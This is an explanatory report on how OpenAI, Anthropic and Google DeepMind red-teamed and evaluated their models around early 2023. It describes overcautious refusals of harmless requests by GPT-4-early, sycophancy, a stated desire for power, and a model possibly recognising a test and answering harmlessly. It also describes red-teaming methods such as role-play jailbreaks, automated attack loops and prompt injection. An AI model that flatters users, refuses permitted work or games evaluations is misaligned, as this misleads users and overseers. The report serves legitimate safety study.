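# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested their models for danger in early 2023

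## What testing a model for danger required, and who the developers were

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In early 2023 only a few companies could train such models, and this report covers three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which merged its laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind that April.

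On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in around the bottom 10%. A model with that much command of law, chemistry and computer code might help someone do serious harm, or might do harm its developers never intended, so it needed testing. Almost everyone able to test such a model either worked for a developer or had a developer's permission. When the American and British governments set out to build their own testing capacity later in 2023, the companies' existing capacity was the obvious standard of comparison.

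### How developers trained the models

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the right token more likely. Repeating this over a large share of the public internet produces a base model. OpenAI said in its release post for GPT-4 that the training text included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, weak and strong reasoning, and a wide range of ideologies. A base model can continue a question with any of these kinds of text, and OpenAI noted that getting one to answer at all takes careful prompting.

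Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, and it can bring out or suppress abilities. The most important form in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare sample answers, and the developer trains a separate scoring model to predict their ratings, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that broke its usage rules and for answering permitted ones, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. A copy of GPT-4 judged the answers.

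RLHF changes what a model tends to do much more than what it knows. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and the two versions did equally well on average. But RLHF made the model much better at rejecting common falsehoods. It also made the model's confidence in an answer a worse guide to its chance of being right, which the base model's confidence had matched quite closely. So a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to comply, and testing one version is not enough to tell how another will behave.

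A developer could, to some extent, work out a model's abilities in advance from its size and training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. It did this by fitting the curve *L(C) = aC^b + c* to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

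The programming forecast, though, covered only problems that every model in the comparison, including the small ones, could solve at least once in a large number of tries, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. This matters for safety testing because the method extrapolated abilities that small models already had in some degree, while a tester looking for danger wants to know about abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI conceded that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". For example, on a task that involved judging whether a past bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before GPT-4 came out, similarly said that large models differ in kind from small ones and change in sudden, unpredictable ways. Developers therefore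 had to train a model before they could test it for new abilities.

### Kinds of test

Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for a poison recipe and, when it refuses, ask for a scene in a novel where an old chemist teaches the recipe to an apprentice. An external red teamer is someone outside the company, paid or unpaid, whom the company gives access to the model for this purpose.

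In an automated evaluation, software puts a fixed set of questions to the model and scores the answers. On the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI published its own evaluation software, OpenAI Evals, with a sample set of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong. Some of the software's templates used GPT-4 to score the answers. Tests like these are easy to repeat on every new version, and OpenAI did so to catch old faults that had come back. But somebody has to think of a failure before writing a question about it, and red teaming is one way to find failures that nobody has thought of yet.

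A developer can use either method to test a model for two different things. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could do something that would cause severe harm, such as help to make a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. A model might fail one kind of test and pass the other.

Alignment is probably the harder of the two to test, because the behaviour testers are looking for may not appear when they prompt for it. Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a novice will struggle to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The company was writing mainly about future systems. It listed milder faults in the models of the time, including bias, dishonesty, flattery of the user and a stated desire for power.

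### What a developer needed

How much of this work a company could do depended on skilled staff, outside experts, time before release, computing power, access to unrestricted versions of the model, and the authority to delay a release.

Staff have to design the tests, run them and interpret the results, and a company's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people did this work. Outside experts supply knowledge that a software company seldom has in-house. An engineer can see that a model has written confident instructions for culturing a pathogen, but it takes a microbiologist to judge whether they would work. OpenAI brought in more than 50 such experts for GPT-4, from fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security.

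Time matters because developers have to fit most of the testing between the end of training and the release. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) put that interval at more than six months for GPT-4. It also accepted that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since nobody can foresee every way people will abuse a product. That limit is a reason to monitor a model after release as well as test it before, though this view also suits the commercial interests of a company with a product to release.

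Computing power limits how many questions testers can put to a model and whether they can fine-tune it and test the results. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" in serving GPT-4 to paying customers, so testers were presumably competing with customers for the same machines. Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs large models because some safety methods do not work on small ones, and gave this as a major reason for the company's existence. Outsiders could not easily judge how much computing a given test should involve, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation and training method, citing competition and safety.

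Testers needed access to an unrestricted version because someone who sees only the finished product cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to help or RLHF has trained it to refuse. OpenAI called the version of its model with minimal safeguards GPT-4-early and the version it had prepared for release GPT-4-launch. It described the risks, tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published together with the model. Much of what outsiders know about the testing comes from this card, which is OpenAI's own account. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, relied on it when comparing OpenAI's precautions with the practices recommended by the US standards agency NIST.

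Authority to delay a launch is the least technical of the six resources. If a red team finds something alarming in the week before a launch, somebody has to be able and willing to stop it, and spending on the other five resources does not guarantee that.

### The developers in March 2023

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Its main backer was Microsoft, which announced an investment of up to $10 billion in January 2023 and supplied the computing. OpenAI said it had designed a supercomputer from the ground up with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, put the staff at around 300 on 25 January 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said 375 that same month, according to a later article in Observer. The figures may differ because of who counted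 and when, and both cover the whole company, including sales and support. Internal documents that Kahn saw projected 2022 spending of $416 million on computing and data, more than four times the $89 million projected for staff.

Anthropic was smaller and younger. It was founded in 2021 by a group of OpenAI employees who thought OpenAI had grown too commercial. They included Dario Amodei, who had led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen policy and safety. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which they believed would let them pursue social responsibility as well as profit. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, counted 160 employees in July 2023; the number in March was probably somewhat lower. Like OpenAI, Anthropic depended on a much larger company for computing. Mollman (2023) described a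 $300 million deal, public from early February, that gave Google a stake of roughly 10% and gave Anthropic money and cloud capacity.

Google DeepMind did not exist when GPT-4 came out. Its predecessors, DeepMind and the Brain team, were separate units. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind sat directly under Google's parent company, Alphabet, while the Brain team belonged to Google Research. Alba and Love (2023) reported the 20 April announcement that the two would merge under Hassabis. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis wrote of a need for greater speed and simpler decision-making, and said the leadership had not yet decided who would sit on the new unit's scientific board. Evidence about "Google DeepMind" in March 2023 is therefore evidence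 about DeepMind, Brain or some other part of Google, and the distinction matters for establishing who could test a particular model.

Headcounts for DeepMind are scarce because other Alphabet companies formally employed its workforce and charged DeepMind for it. Its audited accounts for 2022, the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), therefore give no number of staff. They put the charge for staff and related costs at £594.5 million, down from £969.4 million in 2021. At the exchange rates of the time, that was roughly eight times what OpenAI projected for staff. The ratio surely overstates the difference in headcount, because DeepMind's figure includes share-based pay and other charges, while OpenAI's projected loss for the year excluded employee stock options. The closest figure to a headcount is in Woo's *Google DeepMind*, an organisation chart last updated in September 2025,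 which put the unit at 2,500 employees two years earlier, when it already included Brain. DeepMind probably spent by far the most on staff of the laboratories, but these figures don't show how many of its people tested models for danger.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and keeps it for research |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
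| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing, with a chatbot built with OpenAI's help |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to the public |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of DeepMind and Brain |

The August date appears in *GPT-4*, a reference page on the site LifeArchitect.ai that draws on OpenAI's own paper. By January, Kahn was reporting that GPT-4 was in beta testing and that its release might be imminent. Willison (2023), a software developer, lists both GPT-4 and Claude under 14 March on a dated blog, but added the Claude entry only in February 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) described a few months of closed trials before that day with business partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. The company presented these as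 careful testing "in the wild", but trials with customers are different from a search for dangerous abilities.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay published on the blog Astral Codex Ten shortly before GPT-4's release, disputed OpenAI's claim that gradual releases give society time to adapt. It argued that the releases were coming too fast to study, with ChatGPT in November, Bing in February and GPT-4 expected within months, and that alignment researchers had barely begun to study any of them.

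## Published experiments on red teaming at Anthropic and DeepMind, 2022

Anthropic and DeepMind spent much of 2022 attacking their own chatbots, and four papers from that year describe the work. In two of them, people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and in the other two, language models wrote the tests.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In August 2022, Anthropic published the larger of the two experiments with people, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Conversations usually ended within four turns,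 and the worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks and released them publicly.

The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models were of four types, which differed in their safeguards, and each type came in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

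- The plain model saw one sample conversation, which got it to behave like a chatbot, and had no other safeguard.
- The prompted model saw 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The model with rejection sampling wrote 16 replies to each message. A separate scoring model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model had been through RLHF, with the same scoring model.

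Anthropic called the scoring model a preference model. Workers picked the worse of two replies, and the company fine-tuned language models on these choices to predict which reply in each pair the workers had found less harmful. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on the largest prompted model because this training required many pairs.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had described this process in April. It started with about 42,000 comparisons from red teaming and 44,000 from people who asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In a later phase, Anthropic updated its preference models and chatbots roughly weekly for about five weeks and had the crowdworkers use the new chatbots. The labels were rough, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about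 63% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%.

Ganguli and colleagues used two measures of an attack's success, the worker's own rating and the lowest harmlessness score that the preference model gave any of the assistant's replies in the conversation.

On both measures, the 14 sample conversations made hardly any difference, and rejection sampling made the assistant hard to attack at every size, apparently because it gave evasive answers. By the preference model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling, while the other three types showed no trend with size. By the workers' ratings, however, size made no clear difference for any type.

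### Why size helped the RLHF models

The paper reports this trend but does not test its cause. The trend may be partly circular. As Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote, a model trained to get good scores from the preference model would be expected to get them.

The scores probably improved with size because the larger chatbots were trained with better preference models; circularity does not explain the trend. Anthropic paired each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, and Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models predicted people's choices more accurately. Larger preference models also remained more reliable during long training runs, whereas a chatbot could learn to score well with a small one without producing responses people preferred.

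Rejection sampling complicates this explanation, because it used the same pairing and did not improve with size. Perhaps a rough judge is good enough to throw out the worst of 16 replies, while long training against one teaches a chatbot the judge's mistakes. This is a guess, and no experiment in either paper settles it.

The workers' ratings are the more direct evidence of whether people found a model hard to attack, and they show no trend, but they are noisy. Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate the attack. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The claim that RLHF makes larger models safer under attack therefore rests mostly on scores from one automated judge, which Anthropic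 had also used to train the RLHF models.

### DeepMind's Sparrow and its rules

DeepMind gave its attackers narrower instructions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) introduced Sparrow, a research chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search Google and show the user the passage it relied on. DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, drawing on published research about harmful language and advice from an in-house legal expert. Among other things, Sparrow was not to make threats, offer financial advice, claim to have a body or wander off topic.

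Each participant received one rule, tried to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then judged whether it had. The participants were native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations during development and used them to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. DeepMind then trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, rewarding both replies that people would prefer and replies that followed the rules.

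The finished Sparrow also drafted eight replies to each message and showed only the one with the best combined score. Participants got it to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations.

Despite its better average, Sparrow did no better than simpler versions on five rules, which covered stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind suspected that search results sometimes gave convincing support for a reply that broke a rule. It had also collected less data on the rules against nastier behaviour, to protect its participants. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions had 4,302 ratings, while the rule against threats had only 517. This is a problem with the method, because companies are less willing to ask people to provoke worse behaviour.

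DeepMind also tested whether specific rules worked better than a general one. It compared 538 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule with 540 in which they tried to make it break a general rule against saying anything harmful. Raters agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.37). The specific labels also produced a better classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, it could tell which was which about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier with a single label for harm.

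But the general instruction turned up at least 19 conversations containing harms that none of the specific rules covered. The 8% figure excludes such harms because it covers only the first 18 rules, not the general one.

### Automated red teaming

Both experiments depended on people thinking of attacks one at a time. DeepMind had already published an alternative in February 2022. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, in a loop of three steps:

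1. A language model writes test questions. DeepMind used Gopher for this too. It gave the model the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and had it continue the list, over and over, until there were 500,000 different questions.
2. The chatbot answers every question.
3. A classifier marks each answer as offensive or not. DeepMind made one by fine-tuning a much smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

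The classifier flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so an ordinary user might have run into many of the same answers. Some of the faults could be traced to a cause. For example, one offensive joke that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in its training data.

DeepMind then used the successful questions to get better ones. It showed them to the question-writing model as examples, fine-tuned the model on them, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions that drew offensive answers. With reinforcement learning, more than 40% of the questions drew such answers. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the training had led the model to repeatedly ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which worked well. The 40% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how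 many separate faults the method found. When DeepMind penalised such repetition slightly more, the questions were about as varied and effective as a comparison set written by paid people.

The machine's questions and the people's questions exposed partly different problems. Of the 100 phrases that most often signalled an offensive answer, 37 did not appear in the human comparison data. The people's questions were also much ruder, and 36% of them were offensive.

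The loop was also easy to adapt to other problems, and writing the instruction for a new kind of test usually took a few minutes. To look for leaks of training data, DeepMind replaced the classifier with a search for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the training text, and found 1,709 such answers. It also generated 100,000 questions that asked for a phone number. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 answers. Some of the numbers were real, including a hospital's, which the chatbot gave as its own.

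The loop can find only the failures that its classifier detects, and Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure. DeepMind could train a classifier for offensive language on thousands of labelled conversations, but one that could replace a microbiologist's judgement would have been much harder to build.

Seven months later, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind were using the method to add machine-written hostile questions to Sparrow's training. In *No Offense Taken* (2023), Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku rebuilt the loop at New York University with small, publicly available models. Outside researchers could evidently rebuild the method more easily than they could get access to unreleased models.

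### Evaluations written by models

Ethan Perez, the first author of the DeepMind paper, also worked on Anthropic's crowdworker study. In December 2022 he and others at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, for which language models wrote 154 evaluation datasets. The questions were multiple choice, so a computer could score the answers without judging whether free text was offensive. These were early alignment evaluations, and unlike in the two earlier studies, nobody was trying to provoke the model.

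The best-known result concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer.

Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google soon found the same thing in PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), they used three of the Anthropic tests, which ask for opinions on matters with no correct answer, such as politics. Sycophancy rose with model size, and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased it further. The researchers then tested the models on simple sums with wrong answers. The models could identify the sums as wrong, but they still agreed with a user who endorsed them.

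*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported sycophancy in five commercial assistants and found that preference models sometimes favoured a flattering answer over a true one. This casts some doubt on the preference models that Anthropic and DeepMind relied on. Bai and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2022, when they gave their preference models two answers to a question about American presidential elections. One answer admitted ignorance and the other was fluent but subtly wrong, and the models scored the wrong one much higher. Sycophancy was still a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so much that it had become unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

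Researchers can also use evaluations of this kind to ask a model about its goals, for example whether it wants more power. Anthropic's list of faults in the models of early 2023 included a stated desire for power. However, a model that picks the power-seeking answer in a multiple-choice test may not seek power when it has a task to carry out. It is more worrying that a model that does seek power could recognise the test and pick the harmless answer.

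Model-written questions can also be faulty. Dev (2024), in *Can We Rely on Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking?*, found that they differed from human-written ones in structure, formatting and style, and warned that a company might pass an unsafe model as a result. *improving model written evals for ai safety benchmarking* reports that, for questions about power-seeking, a better method of generating them narrowed the gap, but a simple statistical rule could still separate the model-written questions from the human-written ones about 70% of the time.

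### What the companies could and could not measure

Anthropic's workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks, compared with 8% for the participants who attacked Sparrow and 3.7% for the first batch of questions to Gopher. These rates can't be used to rank the chatbots, because the papers differed in who or what judged the results and in what counted as a failure, and very few of the questions to Gopher were attacks.

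The papers are much better evidence that the labs had working systems for training and testing models. By the end of 2022 Anthropic could turn crowdworkers' judgements into a new preference model within about a week, and DeepMind could test half a million questions without a person reading the answers. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of their crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Six people were enough to design and run the experiments because most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the systems for training large models on which the study depended. Similarly, DeepMind spread Sparrow's training over 64 machines with Google's own AI chips.

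These experiments, however, fall well short as tests for severe danger. Anthropic's workers mostly tried to elicit discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and lying or cheating. Some asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the company did not know whether they had the expertise to judge the answers. It suggested bringing in specialist organisations, as it later did for biology. Nobody in the study tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included code. None of Sparrow's 23 rules mentions weapons, hacking or crime. A chatbot that failed all these tests might have been rude but not severely dangerous, and one that passed them could still have given a competent chemist useful help with a nerve agent.

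The recruitment method probably made this worse. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's attacks. Most of them were paid per task, and some resorted to a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, and it did. This kind of attack does not appear in the public data.

The companies may have known more than they published. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their red-teaming results private, because they can be embarrassing. They had worked in isolation themselves, with no shared standards for choosing red teamers or deciding what counts as a successful attack.

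### What replaced these methods

More powerful approaches have since replaced all four. Anthropic's tool Bloom now generates whole evaluations automatically. Anthropic researchers used it to test 16 leading models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a form of sycophancy, and designed and generated the tests in only a few days.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) is a descendant of DeepMind's loop. It trained an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main products. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In early trials with a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack, much as Gopher had with its questions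 about invisibility. Training against several defenders at once made it look for the particular weaknesses of each.

GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human contestants had on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the same kind of scenario fell below 4%. OpenAI does not conclude that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, since people may come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

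## What OpenAI's release documents report about GPT-4

Unlike the research chatbots that Anthropic and DeepMind attacked in 2022, GPT-4 was a product that OpenAI meant to release to millions of people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* is the fullest first-hand account from that time of how a developer tested such a product. Because OpenAI was describing its own work, the card is better evidence of what the company did and found than of whether it did enough. The card also reports many failures, which are easier to believe than the successes because they reflected badly on OpenAI.

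### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. On 10 March 2023, its own staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch, the version it had prepared for release. OpenAI released the model four days later.

These dates span about seven months. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revising the model, and that it had begun some of the safety work earlier, on unfinished versions. The six months included training the model as well as looking for dangerous abilities. In the launch post, which Willison quoted the same day, OpenAI said it had used the time to align GPT-4, drawing on its adversarial testing and on ChatGPT. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, described the period in Fortune (2023) as about six months of fine-tuning to make the model both safer and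 easier to use. OpenAI did not say how it divided the time between testing and training.

OpenAI gave a date for only one adversarial test of the finished version, the test on 10 March. The outside experts had worked with GPT-4-early and with later versions that had some of the safeguards, but OpenAI did not report giving them the final version. OpenAI had already tested several similar versions, so the final one was not wholly new to its staff. Still, the four days between the test and the launch would have been enough time to call off the launch, but probably not to retrain the model and test it again.

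### The outside experts

OpenAI first chose the subjects to test, based on the harms that earlier language models had caused and the areas in which people were increasingly using such models. It then approached researchers and professionals in 13 fields: fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. More than 50 people took part. Anthropic had not known whether its crowdworkers could judge an answer about explosives, and OpenAI largely avoided that problem by having chemists test the model on chemistry.

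OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds. It started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had people probe them, and adjusted the guess based on what they found. As it added safeguards, it ran further rounds to check whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI reported that most of the testers had extensive higher education or industry experience, and that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its recruitment favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A risk that nobody in those circles worried about therefore probably got little attention, which is a weakness in a search for unknown dangers.

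OpenAI reported the experts' findings mostly in words and gave no success rate for their attacks. It warned that the sample conversations it printed were cherry-picked to illustrate particular problems, so they show that GPT-4-early would do certain things but not how often.

### What the testers had in front of them

OpenAI's experts found GPT-4's base model too hard to use, although a base model appeals to testers who want to know what a model can do, because it hasn't been trained to refuse anything. Most of the system card therefore compares GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, with GPT-4-launch.

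The differences between GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch were large. When asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, GPT-4-early gave steps and GPT-4-launch declined. The same happened with requests about money laundering and unlicensed guns. But in one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4-launch still wrote a disguised antisemitic post when asked.

OpenAI found that GPT-4-early also refused some harmless requests and hedged too much, so testers could not take its refusals at face value either. OpenAI later dealt with this by training "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. The experts who tested GPT-4 had no close equivalent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving a helpful-only model to biology experts so that they could try out their own scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

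### Automated tests

Testing by experts was slow and expensive, and OpenAI was frequently producing new versions of GPT-4. So it built automated tests for categories of content that its rules prohibited, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm or committing crimes. Each test consisted of prompts meant to draw out one category. Software classifiers and human reviewers then judged whether the model's answers contained that kind of content.

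The experts' findings helped OpenAI decide which of these tests to build. OpenAI also focused the tests on areas it was training the model to handle better. This is a sensible way to check whether the training is working, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how the model would perform in areas OpenAI had not thought of.

### How findings became training

Before training GPT-4, OpenAI removed inappropriate erotic text from the pre-training data. Most of the safety training came later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI told them to favour refusals for some kinds of request. OpenAI also added prompts from the red teamers to the training material, and collected extra examples on dangerous chemicals after an expert got GPT-4-early to help with one.

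OpenAI found that after RLHF alone, GPT-4 could still give advice on a crime or refuse an innocent question where the contractors' instructions had been vague. So the company added rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that grade answers against a written rubric. Their grades count towards the reward in training.

One of OpenAI's examples of an innocent question is where to find cheap cigarettes. GPT-4-early refused to answer it, explaining that it could not help people obtain illegal or harmful products. Training on such a question would go roughly like this:

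1. The model in training writes a reply.
2. The grader receives the reply, a rubric written by a person and, optionally, the original question.
3. The grader sorts the reply into one of the rubric's classes. In a simple rubric these might be a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for instance), a reply with prohibited content, and a safe reply that is not a refusal.
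4. OpenAI has marked the cigarette question as safe to answer, so the fourth class earns a reward. If the question had been how to build a bomb, the reward would have gone to a refusal in the right style.
5. The training software combines this reward with the score from RLHF's usual scoring model and adjusts GPT-4.

A later version of GPT-4 told the user that it could not endorse smoking, and then suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores.

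One rubric that OpenAI published had 18 possible answers, lettered A to R. Answer A was for an apology with no reason given and no mention of safety, laws or company policy, and answer B was for a refusal that included an explanation.

DeepMind had needed thousands of labelled conversations to train the model that checked Sparrow's replies against its rules. OpenAI's grader worked from written instructions alone, so in principle the company could add a rule by writing a paragraph. This saved considerable labour, but only a company that already had a model good enough to follow the instructions could do it.

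OpenAI also had its models rewrite prohibited requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the graders to make sure that GPT-4 did not refuse them. For example, a request for help with poisoning a neighbour's dog might become a question about which foods are poisonous to dogs. The aim was to teach GPT-4 to tell prohibited requests from harmless ones, so that it would not refuse anything containing the word "poison".

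The graders were built from GPT-4, the same model they were grading. If GPT-4 failed to detect that a reply would help someone make a toxin, a grader would probably miss it too. OpenAI published no error rate for the graders. Its human reviewers and red teamers were a partial check on them, though few of the reviewers are likely to have known much about toxins.

### The results

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model that had powered ChatGPT until then:

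| What OpenAI measured | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for prohibited content | 82% less often than GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, as OpenAI's policy required | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text when continuing snippets from the web | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points better |
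| Avoiding made-up additions to a text it was given | 29 percentage points better |

The last two rows concern hallucination, a model's tendency to produce confident falsehoods. OpenAI distinguished two kinds. In an open-domain hallucination, the model makes a false claim about the world without reference to any particular source. In a closed-domain hallucination, someone asks the model to use only a given text, such as an article to summarise, and the model adds something that isn't in it.

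OpenAI tackled the two kinds of hallucination separately. For the first, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them in training. For the second, it had GPT-4 list the hallucinations in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them, and check again, up to five times. If a check found no hallucinations, OpenAI used the first and last versions as a pair to train the scoring model. Both GPT-4 and human evaluators then judged the answers to measure progress on the second kind. The 29-point gain therefore depends partly on GPT-4's ratings of its own answers, which makes it somewhat less reliable than the 19-point gain.

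Fewer hallucinations can make a model riskier in some ways. OpenAI pointed out that people who find a model reliable on subjects they know may stop checking it on subjects they don't. More accurate answers are also more useful to someone with bad intentions, and several of the experts' findings on weapons depended on how often the model got things wrong.

The 82% figure is good evidence that the safety training worked as OpenAI intended on the kinds of request it had in mind. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who would not ask directly. The toxicity figure is even weaker evidence about severe danger, because the test used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 text snippets that mostly lead a model toward rude or hateful language.

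### Weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI relied on the experts to test for severe dangers. They put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find information that was public but hard to locate, and to explain it to non-experts. People without formal scientific training stood to gain the most.

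The experts also found serious weaknesses. GPT-4's answers were often too vague or impractical to use, or contained mistakes that would have delayed a weapon-maker. Longer answers and instructions with many steps had more errors. The experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. A weapon-maker also needs more than information, and export controls and licences often make the materials and equipment difficult to get.

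This was a real evaluation of a dangerous capability, and OpenAI was right to compare the model with a search engine, because what matters is how much the model adds to what people can already find. But OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the number of people who tried them or the average time saved, so readers cannot tell whether saving hours in "some cases" was a large effect or a small one. The experts also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 in this way.

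GPT-4's abilities also depended on the tools it was connected to, so testing the chatbot by itself would have missed some of them. One tester linked it to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. GPT-4 used these to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless stand-in, but OpenAI acknowledged that the same approach could work for dangerous compounds.

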